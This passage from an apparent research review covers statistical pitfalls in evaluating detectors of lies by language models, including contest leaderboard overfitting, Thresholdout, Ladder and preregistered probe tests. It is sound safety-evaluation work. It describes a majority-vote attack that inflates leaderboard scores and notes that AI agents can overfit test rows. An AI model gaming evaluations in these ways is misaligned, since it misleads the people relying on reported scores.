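|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.74 | 0.59 to 0.63 | below 0.0005 |
| Education and income | 0.68 | 0.58 to 0.63 | below 0.0005 |
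| Religion and party | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.52 | below 0.0005 |
| Race and party | 0.61 | 0.41 to 0.52 | below 0.0005 |
| Race and ideology | 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.41 | 0.0025 |
| Race and religion | 0.45 | 0.21 to 0.32 | 0.0155 |

All six are significant after correction for the search, but every held-out correlation is lower than the selected one. For race and religion, the correlation fell by 29–53%, and the choice of head changed so much between samples that Robbani calls it a lottery.

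Subtracting the average inflation of the shuffled runs doesn't give a corrected score either. In the example with 16 probes, shuffled searches would average 0.646, which is 0.146 above chance and close to the true bias of 0.13. But when one probe is clearly better than the rest, its score has hardly any bias, so subtracting 0.146 would make it much too low.

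## Repeated scoring on one test set and the reusable holdout

Nested validation and label shuffling require a search that a script can repeat. They don't work when a developer reads a score, has an idea and writes a different detector, because nobody can rerun the developer's thinking on other data. Contestants in Aletheia's Quest, the lie-detection contest of July 2026, searched this way for a month.

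### A month of leaderboard scores

Cadenza Labs, a research group whose members co-wrote Liars' Bench, organised the contest with the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that lets researchers run large open-weight models remotely. Nine independent teams supplied the data. The rules in Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) ranked detectors by average AUROC over test datasets that contestants never saw.

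During the main phase, teams could submit a detector every 30 minutes and see its score on two validation sets, Iris and Notus. Each set covered models from the Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron families, and a detector had half an hour to process a dataset of 400 rows. Thirty teams signed up, and 19 made at least one submission.

At that pace, four weeks allow 1,344 submissions. EleutherAI had made 26 by the end of the second week and did most of its search outside the leaderboard. Two researchers, working with coding agents, built about 290 detectors in a month and tried them on 27 datasets. They submitted the better of their two lines of work to the leaderboard, and its score became the one to beat. Many of their submissions were meant to test a hypothesis they had written down beforehand rather than to get the top score.

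| Detector | Iris, mean AUROC | Notus, mean AUROC | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' judge | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| EleutherAI, black-box | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI, white-box | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

Black-box detectors could talk to the suspect model and use a smaller judge, while white-box detectors could also read the suspect's activations. On the last day, a team called SAIN overtook EleutherAI with a rapid series of small improvements. It finished with scores of roughly 0.97 on the white-box leaderboard and 0.95 on the black-box one.

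If each of the six combinations of model and dataset had 200 lies and 200 honest replies, the Hanley-McNeil formula gives EleutherAI's overall white-box score a standard error of about 0.005. Two detectors with errors correlated at 0.85 would then typically differ by 0.003 by chance. EleutherAI also found that submissions near the top of the leaderboard with scores a few thousandths apart could behave very differently on a new kind of deception. In response, it assembled 28 datasets with 6,168 rows, called the gauntlet, and relied less on the leaderboard.

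### The fall on unseen test sets

The organisers scored the final entries on ten held-out datasets. Al Zami and colleagues recomputed the averages over the eight datasets they could use, and the best white-box entry averaged 0.868.

This figure limits how well any other team could have done. SAIN's average on the eight sets was at most 0.868, so if the team entered the detector that topped the leaderboard, that detector's AUROC fell by at least 0.10. On the same assumption, the AUROC of EleutherAI's white-box detector fell by at least 0.077.

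On seven of the eight sets, at least one entry had an AUROC of 0.865 or higher. The exception was a set of Blood on the Clocktower games, in which players bluff about their roles. The best entry reached 0.610 on that set's 200 lies and 200 honest replies, and Al Zami and colleagues found that 2.5% of random directions score above 0.625 on it. Taking the best entry separately for each of the eight sets gives an average of 0.901, which is 0.033 higher than the best average for any single entry.

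These falls reflect both optimistic bias, because the teams had tuned their detectors to the rows of Iris and Notus, and distribution shift, because the test sets contained different lies from different models. The organisers could separate the two effects by holding back some rows from the same sources as Iris and Notus and scoring each final entry on them.

Without such rows, the size of the noise allows a rough estimate. If a team picked the best of 290 equally good detectors by leaderboard score, that score would be too high by 0.014 with independent errors and by 0.005 with errors correlated at 0.85. A fall of 0.10 is about 20 standard errors. Related transcripts could make the standard error two or three times larger, but the fall would still be much larger than selection would produce.

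Changing the data can easily lower scores by this much. EleutherAI's white-box detector scored 0.084 lower on Notus than on Iris, though the team had tuned it on both. Hopkins and colleagues' fine-tuned detectors also generalised poorly to new kinds of lies. EleutherAI also fitted more than ten linear probes, mostly on the organisers' development data, and several dropped towards chance or below it when first tested on the leaderboard's data. Distribution shift therefore probably caused most of the fall on the test sets.

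### Why nobody can count the candidates

The estimate of 0.014 assumes that a team writes all 290 detectors before it sees any score, but real teams choose what to try next after seeing scores. In the first week, a team called yy reached a balanced accuracy of 0.90 with a black-box detector, while EleutherAI was at 0.71. The organisers later disqualified yy for using a stronger judge than the rules allowed, but by then EleutherAI had already decided to concentrate on black-box methods because of yy's score. A count of EleutherAI's own submissions would not capture that influence.

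Statisticians call it adaptive reuse when an analyst uses results on a test set to decide what to try next on the same set. The relevant count is then the number of detectors the team could have ended up with if the scores had been different. Team JSR's *Aletheia's Quest white-box probe*, for example, reads layer 23 of a small Qwen model, averages the last 16 tokens and compares them with the last 24. The published file specifies those settings, but it can't list the ones the team would have chosen after a different early score.

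The number of possible outcomes grows very fast. If a developer learns only whether each attempt scored above or below some mark, 290 attempts have 2²⁹⁰ possible histories, and each could lead to a different final detector. The upper bound derived earlier, σ√(2 ln K), still holds if K counts all of them. For accuracy on 400 replies, σ is at most 0.025, and the bound becomes

0.025 × √(2 × 290 × ln 2) ≈ 0.50

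which is the whole distance from guessing to perfection.

A simple attack comes surprisingly close to this bound. A contestant writes k detectors that call each transcript a lie or honest at random, using a fixed scrambling of its text so that the verdict never changes. Each scores near 50%. The contestant reverses every detector that scored below 50% and then submits the majority vote of all k. On n test replies, half of them lies, each reversed or unreversed detector is now right slightly more often than not, with probability of about 1/2 + 0.40/√n. The vote adds up these small advantages and is right on a share of about

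Φ( 0.80 √(k/n) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares this with the best single random detector on 400 replies.

| Scored submissions | Best single detector | Majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 55% | 58% | 50% |
| 290 | 57% | 75% | 50% |
| 1,344 | 58% | 93% | 50% |

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes such a boosting attack on contest leaderboards. An honest developer who keeps every change that raised the score and drops those that lowered it is unintentionally doing a milder version of the same thing. The bias from each accepted change may be tiny, but these biases accumulate.

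*Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tests a model that answers questions about transcripts as a detector of alignment failures, measures "selection inflation" by picking the best question on half of the items, scoring it on the other half, and comparing that score with the best any question reached there, averaged over 20 grouped splits. Questions tailored to a particular failure added little when chosen this way. The method suits a list of questions that doesn't depend on the scores. After an adaptive search, both halves have already influenced which candidates exist, so the measured inflation will be too small. To avoid this, the developer has to set the second half aside before the first attempt.

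### Thresholdout, line by line

The safest remedy is to use a fresh test set for every question that depends on earlier answers, but this is impractical for most developers. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a more practical remedy in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. The developer works freely with the training data but can query the holdout, the data reserved for checking, only through an algorithm that reveals very little about it.

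Their algorithm, Thresholdout, needs a training set, a holdout set of n rows, a tolerance T, a noise scale σ and a budget B. All its noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and peaks at zero. Noise of scale s has an average size of s. For a lie detector evaluated by its accuracy, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Draw noise γ of scale 2σ and set the working threshold to T + γ.
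2. Take the developer's next detector. If the budget has run out, refuse to answer.
3. Draw new noise η of scale 4σ.
4. Calculate the detector's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout. If the two differ by no more than T + γ + η, return the training accuracy and go back to step 2.
5. Otherwise draw noise ξ of scale σ and return the holdout accuracy plus ξ.
6. Reduce the budget by one, draw a new γ, and go back to step 2.

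Here is an invented run with T = 0.04, σ = 0.01 and a budget of 10.

| Detector | Training accuracy | Holdout accuracy | Noisy threshold | Answer | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.045 | 0.82 | 10 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.033 | 0.796 | 9 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.052 | 0.84 | 9 |

For A and C, the developer learns only that the training accuracy is about right. Detector B had overfitted its training data, so the developer gets a corrected figure, which includes noise of 0.006, and this uses some of the budget. The answer for C is 0.03 above its holdout accuracy, which is within the tolerance.

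### What the algorithm guarantees

The proof uses differential privacy, a standard developed for releasing statistics about confidential data. An algorithm has privacy parameter ε if replacing any one row changes the probability of any set of answers by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1 the factor is 1.11, so the answers the developer received would have been about as likely with a different row in its place. A detector built from these answers therefore can't fit individual rows closely, whatever the developer later does with the answers.

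For Thresholdout the parameter is easy to trace. Replacing one of n rows changes an accuracy by at most 1/n, and Laplace noise of scale σ hides a change of that size with a parameter of 1/(σn). The costs of B noisy answers add up to B/(σn). The noisy comparisons in step 4 cost the same again, so

ε = 2B / (σn)

Comparisons below the threshold don't count toward this total, so Thresholdout can answer far more queries than its budget as long as most of the developer's detectors don't overfit.

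Suppose a developer plans m queries and wants every answer to be within τ of the detector's true accuracy, with probability at least 1 − β. Dwork and colleagues set T to 3τ/4 and σ to τ/(96 ln(4m/β)). They prove that the guarantee holds until B of the detectors have training accuracies more than τ/2 away from the truth. One sufficient condition on the holdout is that n is at least as large as both

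16B / (στ)  and  64 ln(12m/β) / τ²

The required number of rows, n, grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries, m, so m can be exponential in n. But the constants are so large that for 290 detectors, a budget of 10, a tolerance of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the condition requires about 62 million replies. If the developer had fixed the 290 detectors in advance, 1,872 independent replies would give the same accuracy guarantee. Even collecting a separate test set of that size for each detector would take only about 543,000 replies. Dwork and colleagues don't intend the constants for practical use and chose much less noise for their own experiment.

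### The experiment on random labels

Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training rows and 10,000 holdout rows, each with 10,000 attributes drawn from a normal distribution. They assigned every label by a coin toss, so no classifier could be better than guessing. They then simulated an analyst who followed a common procedure.

1. Measure how strongly each attribute correlates with the label, on the training set and on the holdout.
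2. Keep the attributes whose two correlations have the same sign and are both at least 1/√n, which is 0.01 here.
3. Of these, take the k attributes with the strongest training correlations.
4. Let each attribute vote for a label according to the sign of its correlation.
5. Report the accuracy of the vote.

With 500 attributes, the classifier averaged more than 63% accuracy on both the training and holdout data over 100 runs. Its accuracy on fresh data was 50%.

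A short calculation accounts for the 63%. About 5% of the attributes, or roughly 500, pass step 2 by luck. Their average holdout correlation is 1.5 times the 0.01 cutoff. Together, these small correlations shift the vote towards the right label by 7.6, while the random part of the vote has a standard deviation of √500, or 22.4. The ratio is 0.34, and Φ(0.34) is 0.63. The procedure amounts to the majority-vote attack, but the analyst believed that the holdout was confirming each attribute.

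The researchers repeated the experiment with Thresholdout between the analyst and the holdout, using a tolerance T of 0.04, a noise parameter of 0.01 and normal instead of Laplace noise. The classifier then had essentially no advantage on the holdout. This was because an attribute's training and holdout correlations typically differ by only 0.014, so Thresholdout usually returned the training correlation and the holdout had almost no influence on which attributes the analyst chose. The accuracies that Thresholdout reported could still be off by up to the tolerance of 0.04.

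A mechanism that gave no answers would also prevent overfitting, so the researchers added a case with a real signal to find. They shifted 20 of the attributes by 0.06 in the direction of the label, enough for a classifier using only those 20 to reach about 61% accuracy. With Thresholdout, the analyst still found a good classifier, and its reported accuracy agreed with its accuracy on fresh data.

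Cross-validation and bootstrapping would not have helped the original analyst, because both would have used the same rows to check the attributes and to score the final vote. Selecting the attributes separately inside each fold would have worked for this procedure, because a script can repeat it. Thresholdout also works for analysts who decide each step as they go.

### Thresholdout on 400 replies

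The experiment had 10,000 holdout rows, and a contest dataset has 400. With 400 independent replies, a budget of 10 and noise of scale 0.01, the privacy parameter is

ε = 2 × 10 / (0.01 × 400) = 5

With ε = 5, replacing a single reply could make some set of answers 148 times as likely. The simplest version of the proof requires ε to be no larger than the error the developer is willing to accept. An accuracy estimate can't be off by more than 1, so this version gives no useful guarantee when ε is 5.

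The developer can reduce ε by adding noise. The table shows how much is necessary with a budget of 10.

| Independent replies | ε with noise of scale 0.01 | Noise scale needed for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 10 |
| 400 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 2,400 | 0.83 | 0.083 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 20,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

For 400 replies, noise of scale 0.5 would hide any difference between two detectors, since a perfect detector scores only 0.5 higher than guessing. The first row also matters, because if the 400 replies come from 20 scenarios, the scenarios are the independent units and the protection is weaker by another factor of 20.

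These are worst-case limits, and Thresholdout might still reduce overfitting on 400 replies, as it did in the random-label experiment with less noise than the proof requires. The more immediate problem is that the budget could run out quickly. A probe with thousands of inputs can fit its training data perfectly but get only 80% on the holdout. With such probes, the gap between training and holdout accuracy would exceed the threshold on every query, and the tenth query would exhaust the budget.

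Dwork and colleagues point out that the first estimate doesn't have to come from the training set. A developer could use cross-validated accuracy, which should be much closer to the holdout's. But on 400 replies, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 0.02. If the cross-validated figure is about as noisy, the two would differ by more than 0.04 in about 16% of queries by chance, and a budget of 10 would last about 63 detectors. A one-sided version of the algorithm, which reacts only when the first estimate is too high, would roughly double that number.

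### Adapting it to AUROC

Thresholdout handles averages in which each row contributes a number between 0 and 1. Accuracy has this form, but AUROC averages over pairs of one lie and one honest reply. With n₁ lies and n₀ honest replies, each lie is in n₀ of the n₁n₀ pairs, so replacing it can change the AUROC by up to 1/n₁. Replacing an honest reply can change it by up to 1/n₀. The noise has to be scaled to the larger of these two values.

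With 200 lies and 200 truthful replies, one reply can change the AUROC by 1/200 instead of 1/400. The same noise gives a privacy parameter of 10, and reducing it to 0.1 takes noise of scale 1. One reply can have a larger effect when the set is uneven. One of the contest's test sets had 26 lies among 172 replies, so replacing one lie could change the AUROC by 0.038. Dwork and colleagues note that their simpler privacy argument extends to any measure that one row can change only slightly, so it also covers AUROC, given more noise or more data.

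A developer can also turn AUROC into an ordinary average by matching each lie with one honest reply, once and at random, and calculating the share of pairs in which the lie scores higher. The expected value is the same, but the estimate is noisier because it uses 200 pairs instead of all 40,000. At a true AUROC of 0.80, the standard error rises from 0.022 to 0.028. Each pair counts as one row, so the formulas above apply with n = 200.

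### Revealing only a pass or a fail

Adding noise to answers about the holdout limits what a developer learns, and so does shortening them. Dwork and colleagues also describe SparseValidate, which answers yes-or-no questions about the holdout and stops after a fixed number of "yes" answers. Its guarantee comes from counting the possible sequences of answers.

In *The Generic Holdout*, Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) build on the simplest case, in which the developer explores one part of the data freely and uses the holdout only to check whether a detector passes a fixed bar. If the search ends at the first pass, the developer reaches the 50th attempt only after 49 failures, so a developer with a given way of working would always arrive at the same 50th detector. A search of 290 attempts can therefore produce only 290 detectors, exactly as if the developer had listed them in advance.

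For accuracy on n independent replies, let N be the number of detectors that a search could produce. With 95% confidence, none of them has a measured accuracy that exceeds its true accuracy by more than

margin = √( ln(N / 0.05) / 2n )

The table applies this to 400 replies.

| Search | Possible detectors N | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| One detector, fixed in advance | 1 | 0.061 |
| 290 detectors, fixed in advance | 290 | 0.104 |
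| 290 attempts, pass or fail, ending at the first pass | 290 | 0.104 |
| The same, ending at the third pass | 4 million | 0.151 |
| 290 attempts, told each time whether the score was above or below a mark | 2²⁹⁰ | 0.505 |

If the bar is 0.85 and a detector passes within 290 attempts, the developer can therefore claim a true accuracy of at least 0.746. This bound is modest, but it holds however the developer reacted to the failures. A failure doesn't show how far the detector fell short, so the developer has to rely on the exploration data to improve it. The developer also has to choose a realistic bar, because the search never ends if no detector can reach it.

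A contest has to produce a ranking, so a pass or a fail isn't enough. Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm changes a contestant's displayed score only when a new submission beats it by more than a fixed step. The leaderboard then shows the new score rounded to the nearest multiple of that step. Otherwise, it repeats the old score. With steps of 0.02, one contestant's successive submissions scoring 0.801, 0.812, 0.787 and 0.834 would appear as 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.84.

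This defeats the majority-vote attack, because random detectors rarely beat the best score by a whole step and the contestant can't tell which of them did slightly better than 50%. The guarantee is again weak for small sets. The best score can rise from 0.50 to 1.00 in at most ten steps of 0.05, but those steps can occur at many different points among 290 submissions. The counting method used in the table then gives about 4 × 10¹⁹ possible detectors and a margin of 0.245.

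Rogers and colleagues (2019) tighten these results in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*. They observe that the worst-case bounds for adaptive queries are often no better than those from splitting the data and using a new piece for each question. In their method, a heuristic proposes an answer and an error margin, and a holdout checks the proposal. If it passes, the analyst learns little more than that it passed. The resulting intervals depend on how good the guesses are and can be far narrower than the worst-case ones.

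Better bounds can't remove the ordinary noise in 400 replies. Splitting them among ten questions leaves 40 for each, and an accuracy of 80% then has a standard error of 6.3 percentage points. A developer with so little data does better to use it for fewer questions, for instance by doing all the exploration on other data and using the 400 replies to check one or two finished detectors.

### Large benchmarks held up well

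Thousands of researchers have tuned models on the same test images for years, so accuracies on the most popular machine learning benchmarks should be badly inflated if adaptive reuse does as much damage as it could. Recht and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by collecting new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

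The researchers concluded that accuracy fell mainly because the new images were slightly harder, not because of adaptive overfitting. Models kept nearly the same order, and each gain on the old images came with a larger gain on the new ones. If overfitting had been the main cause, the newest and most heavily tuned models should have lost the most, and gains should have shrunk on the new images. Even a careful attempt to copy ImageNet's test set produced a distribution shift that lowered accuracy by more than ten points, which is a reason to be cautious about blaming overfitting for the fall in Aletheia's Quest.

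*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) measured optimistic bias more directly. It covered more than a hundred contests on the website Kaggle, where entrants see their scores on one part of the test data and the final ranking uses another. The two parts usually come from the same source, so the difference between the scores is a nearly pure measure of optimistic bias. The study found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

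The similarity of competing models, discussed earlier, is one explanation. Another is that honest contestants try ideas that might work for general reasons, rather than attacking the leaderboard. Most of these ideas can't raise the score by exploiting individual test rows.

### Small test sets and search by AI agents

Lie-detection test sets lack the protection that ImageNet's size gave it against repeated scoring. Researchers usually report ImageNet results on 50,000 images, where an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points on 400 replies. The same search with equally similar candidates could therefore inflate the score about 11 times as much on the smaller set. A negligible inflation of 0.1 points on ImageNet would correspond to more than a full point on 400 replies.

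AI agents also make each attempt much faster. EleutherAI's 290 detectors amount to fewer than five per researcher per day, while an agent that scores one variant a minute would make 1,344 attempts in under 23 hours. Most of these variants would probably be similar to one another, which limits the optimistic bias. But an agent that inspects individual mistakes can also write rules that fix just those rows, and similarity between variants doesn't limit the bias from such rules.

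Published results from automated search are encouraging so far. Anthropic had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of alignment failure. Each agent worked with a fixed set of benchmarks, and the researchers then tested the best method on a benchmark not used in the search. The best methods significantly reduced the targeted failures and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, so their effects were real. Their scores during the search could still have been too high, because a method can keep most of its benefit on new data and lose some of its apparent lead. The agents were also improving models' behaviour, and a held-out benchmark for that is easier to find than the trusted examples of a new kind of lie needed to test a lie detector.

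A developer can rerun an agent's search from the beginning, unlike a human's. The developer can shuffle the labels, give the agent the same time and feedback, and see how high it scores. If it reaches 0.60 on 400 replies with shuffled labels, that score measures how far this agent can overfit with this much feedback. The developer can also use nested validation, which means withholding one fold, letting a new copy of the agent search on the others, and scoring the resulting detector on the withheld fold. With five folds, this requires five complete searches, and each copy must start without notes or memory from the others.

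## Preregistration and frozen protocols

A reusable holdout limits what a developer learns from the test data. In preregistration, the developer writes down the finished detector, the data, the metric and the criterion for success before scoring the test data, which limits what they can change afterwards. Because the developer scores only one detector, they can't pick one that scored well by luck, so the score has no optimistic bias.

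### What the document should fix

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) splits a preregistration into two parts. Before training anything, the developer completes part A, which states the research question, the outcome to predict, how the training and test sets will be built, the metrics and the baselines. After choosing a model but before testing it, the developer completes part B, which records the final method and its settings, any changes to part A, and whether anyone has already accessed the test data. Between the two parts, the developer can search freely over layers and prompts, provided the search doesn't use the test data.

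Part B alone would remove the bias from choosing a configuration, but Part A is needed because developers can also choose the question. Hofman and colleagues show this with social media data. A model can predict whether a post will get at least ten reposts with close to 100% accuracy, but when the task is to predict the number of reposts, similar data explain only about 35% of the variation. A lie detector's results also depend on the question chosen. The probe described earlier had an AUROC of 0.936 but flagged none of the lies at its threshold.

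Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, adds details specific to language models: the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the rule for refused or malformed replies, and the number of prompts tried during development. To show why these details matter, she tested whether models' estimates drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. Across 2,430 reasonable versions of the experiment, the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative.

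A short protocol for a lie detector could look like this invented one.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The probe ranks lies above honest replies better than a judge does |
| Model | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, exact version and numerical precision |
| Test data | 200 new scenarios with one lie and one honest reply each, sharing no question or system prompt with the development data |
| Exclusions | Scenarios in which a reply hits the length limit or two labellers disagree |
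| Probe | Layer 22, average over all reply tokens, λ = 10, weights in an attached file |
| Judge | Exact model version and full prompt, attached |
| Threshold | The attached value, which flagged 1% of 2,000 ordinary chat replies |
| Metric | AUROC, with balanced accuracy at the threshold as a secondary result |
| Success | The 95% interval for the probe's AUROC minus the judge's, from resampling scenarios, is above zero |
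| If a step fails | If the exclusions remove over 10% of scenarios, report "no result"; never substitute another layer, prompt or metric |
| History | 40 probes and 6 judge prompts tried; nobody has scored the test data |

Developers often don't specify in advance what happens after a test fails. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) describes a stricter routine, in which the researchers word the claim for each possible outcome in advance and never lower a threshold or add random seeds after seeing data. All three of their first-stage tests failed, and each failure determined the design of the next stage. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a probe failed its preregistered test on 293 pairs of examples. The researchers then declared the test set used up and ruled out using it to select new methods.

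The developer should also check that a good detector is likely to pass. With 200 lies and 200 honest replies, an AUROC near 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.016. If the errors in the probe's and the judge's AUROCs correlate at 0.5, the difference between the two AUROCs has the same standard error. A probe whose true AUROC is 0.05 higher than the judge's would then meet the success criterion about 88% of the time, but one with an advantage of 0.02 would do so only about a quarter of the time.

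### Who can confirm the date

A preregistration is only useful if it is older than the results, and readers can check this to very different degrees.

A public registry run by an outside organisation, such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, dates the document and keeps a copy. The developer can keep the document private until publication, so rivals can't copy the idea.

A time-stamped file is less work. Hofman and colleagues suggest saving the two forms in the project's code repository, which records when each version was added. Other researchers publish a hash, a short string computed from a file. Editing even one character of the file changes the hash. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists dated protocols with the first characters of their hashes, including one for an experiment that was never run. A hash can show that the file is unchanged, but it doesn't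 show when the developer wrote it unless someone else dated the hash. Developers can also set the dates in a repository on their own computer, so a copy on an outside server is better evidence.

An author's own statement that a study was preregistered is the weakest evidence that it was. *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (Jessica Hullman, 2024) discusses a retracted *Nature Human Behaviour* paper on how to make findings replicable. According to the retraction notice, the paper described its analyses as preregistered, but those supporting its main claim were not.

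Al Zami and colleagues provide the most detailed preregistered tests of a lie detector covered here. They froze their contest protocol by hash but share the preregistration documents only on request, so readers cannot verify the timing from the paper alone. Their results make the timing more believable, because researchers who invented a preregistration afterwards would have little reason to include so many failed predictions.

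### Six tests against random characters

Their main detector adds the scores from two directions, the role-play direction described earlier and a knowledge direction. To find the knowledge direction, the researchers took 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can answer. After each question they wrote the same denial of knowledge, as if the model had given it. The denial is false only when the model knows the answer. They then subtracted the average activations for the unanswerable questions from those for the answerable ones. The detector uses ordinary chat to put both scores on a common scale and gives them equal weight.

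The role-play direction extends an earlier one that other researchers published, which used 15 characters. Al Zami and colleagues saw the earlier direction fail on lies about hazardous knowledge, so they added ten characters who deny or admit knowing something. Because those lies influenced the detector's design, they couldn't also serve as a fresh test of it.

The researchers preregistered tests of whether randomly chosen characters would do as well as the ones they had designed. They drew 35 characters from a public collection of 274, divided them at random into groups of the same sizes as their own, and built directions from them. They made 99 such divisions. A test passed if its p-value was at most 0.025, meaning that at most one of the 99 random divisions matched the designed characters. Because 99 divisions can't give a p-value below 0.01, they drew another 9,999 to calculate p-values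 corrected for running six tests.

| Test | Designed characters | Random median | Random 97.5th percentile | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer between datasets | 0.916 | 0.524 | 0.828 | 0.002 |
| Mean over five benchmark datasets | 0.899 | 0.609 | 0.814 | 0.002 |
| Transfer with the knowledge direction added | 0.922 | 0.812 | 0.891 | 0.002 |
| Held-out lies | 0.977 | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.002 |
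| Lies about hazardous knowledge | 0.912 | 0.648 | 0.938 | 0.144 |
| Gain over the earlier direction | 0.101 | −0.005 | 0.253 | 0.165 |

The first four results are good evidence that a developer's choice of characters matters. The fifth test failed on the lies the new characters were designed to catch.

The last failed test concerns one of the paper's main exploratory findings, that the ten new characters raised the mean AUROC by 0.101. About one in six random extensions gained at least as much. But the test was impossible to pass, because it required a gain of about 0.253, based on the random extensions, and the earlier direction already had a mean AUROC of 0.798, so even a perfect detector would have gained only 0.202. The random extensions could gain more because many of them started from much worse directions. The failure therefore leaves the claimed gain unsupported but is not much evidence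 against it. Adding random characters to the earlier direction itself would have been a fairer comparison.

All the random divisions also reuse a single draw of 35 characters, and another draw could move the percentiles.

### From the benchmark to the contest

Before reading any test row of the Aletheia's Quest contest data, the researchers specified one main result in the frozen protocol, that of the combined detector at the middle layer with the model's written reasoning removed. The next table compares that result with the exploratory scores on the benchmark and with scores on new replies from Llama. The new replies are 1,730 lies and 498 honest answers, generated under system prompts that the researchers had not used elsewhere.

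| Data | Combined detector | Role-play direction alone | Ordinary probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five benchmark datasets, exploratory | 0.906 | 0.899 | 0.778 |
| New replies from Llama | 0.960 | 0.977 | 0.971 |
| Eight contest datasets, frozen protocol | 0.657 | 0.705 | 0.784 |

The ordinary probe would have ranked 5th among the contest's 30 entries, the role-play direction 11th and the combined detector 16th. The combined detector beat the probe by 0.128 on the benchmark but trailed it by 0.127 on the contest data.

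The benchmark lead was fragile because it came almost entirely from the insider-trading dataset, where the probe ranked most lies below honest replies. Without that dataset, both detectors average about 0.889. The lead was real on these five datasets and had a narrow confidence interval, but that interval came from resampling their replies, so it didn't measure how much the lead depended on a single dataset.

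Optimistic bias probably explains little of the fall from 0.906 to 0.657. The detector did well on new replies from Llama, but the contest used other models and other kinds of lies. Distribution shift is therefore the more likely cause, and preregistration can't prevent it.

The frozen protocol prevented the researchers from choosing a better result afterwards. It also listed secondary conditions, one of which kept the written reasoning. In that condition, the combined detector averaged 0.758 and the role-play direction averaged 0.799, which would have placed them 7th and 3rd respectively. Keeping the reasoning may be better. But without a main result named in advance, a paper could have reported third place as its headline, and readers would not have known about the 16th-place result.

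The researchers recorded two deviations from the protocol, one of which concerned a fine-tuned model called Echoblast. Its dataset failed a required check on development data because replies labelled as Echoblast's looked like the original model's. The researchers accepted the dataset anyway, based on the text of its test replies. The combined detector scored 0.189 on it, its worst result. Without Echoblast, the combined detector would average 0.724 and the probe 0.786, so including it lowered the main result but didn't change which detector came out ahead.

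The other deviation concerned long transcripts of Blood on the Clocktower games. The protocol allowed the researchers to shorten a transcript only after it had failed to fit on the server, but once one had failed, they shortened all the others that were too long without waiting for each to fail. This affected one of the eight datasets, so an error of 0.10 in its AUROC would change the average by only about 0.013.

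*When and how to deviate from a preregistration* (2024) recommends judging a deviation by how it affects the validity of the conclusion and the severity of the test, which is roughly how likely the test was to expose a false claim. Neither deviation made the contest test easier to pass.

### The 150-question extension

Al Zami and colleagues had built the role-play direction from the characters' answers to 30 questions, all asking for workplace advice. They preregistered the prediction that more varied questions would give a better detector, froze 120 new questions and generated 27,000 more replies. Thirty of the new questions were similar to the originals, to separate the effect of variety from that of having more questions. The other 90 varied the topic, the format and the type of deception.

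The prediction failed. Adding the 30 similar questions gave a mean AUROC of 0.904 on the benchmark, while adding 30 varied ones gave a median of 0.890 over 200 random selections. A direction built from all 150 questions scored 0.881, lower than the 0.911 for a direction built from just ten of the original questions. The larger set lowered the AUROC on lies about hazardous knowledge by 0.134, mostly because of questions to which an honest character replies "I don't know".

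The protocol also had a rule for choosing the question set for the final test of the combined detector. If several sets scored within 0.005 of each other, the researchers would use the largest. Four sets came within 0.003, so they used all 150 questions. In the final test, the 150-question version scored 0.006 higher than the 30-question version on the new Llama replies and 0.024 lower on a model fine-tuned to hide the user's gender. The rule prevented the researchers from choosing whichever version suited their argument, but it didn't produce a better detector.

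### A pass mark missed by 0.0035

The replication of the Apollo Research probes on smaller models is harder to judge. The researcher reproduced all nine published AUROCs from Apollo's released scores, then recorded a minimum score of 0.94 for the replication, which scored 0.9365. After switching from a single split to cross-validation, the researcher reported the miss and continued.

The result fails the recorded criterion, and the researcher was right to report it as a failure. But it is weak evidence that the probe's true AUROC is below 0.94. With 203 lies and 84 honest replies, the standard error is about 0.013, nearly four times the shortfall. A probe with a true AUROC of 0.95 would score below 0.94 about 20% of the time, and it would need a true AUROC of about 0.955 to pass nine times out of ten. A score of 0.9435 would likewise have been weak evidence that the true AUROC is above 0.94.

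The researcher changed the method after seeing results, which is usually a reason for suspicion. Here the change was prompted by the spread between seeds, and cross-validation removed the option of keeping a lucky seed. The change also led to a failure, so it didn't rescue the result. A protocol written beforehand could have specified cross-validation, since the researcher already knew how few honest dialogues there were.

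The importance of missing a preset threshold depends on how much the study's conclusions rely on it. The researcher used this one to check that the small models' activations had been read correctly before testing how well probes transfer between datasets. A faulty reading would have pushed the AUROC towards 0.5, but the scores rose with the size of the Llama model, from 0.863 to 0.908 to 0.936. This was a sensible reason to continue, though the researcher gave it only after missing the threshold. The main finding, a mean AUROC of 0.468 on other datasets, would hardly change if the first score had been 0.94. The miss would have mattered much more if the researcher had claimed that the small models' probes match Apollo's.

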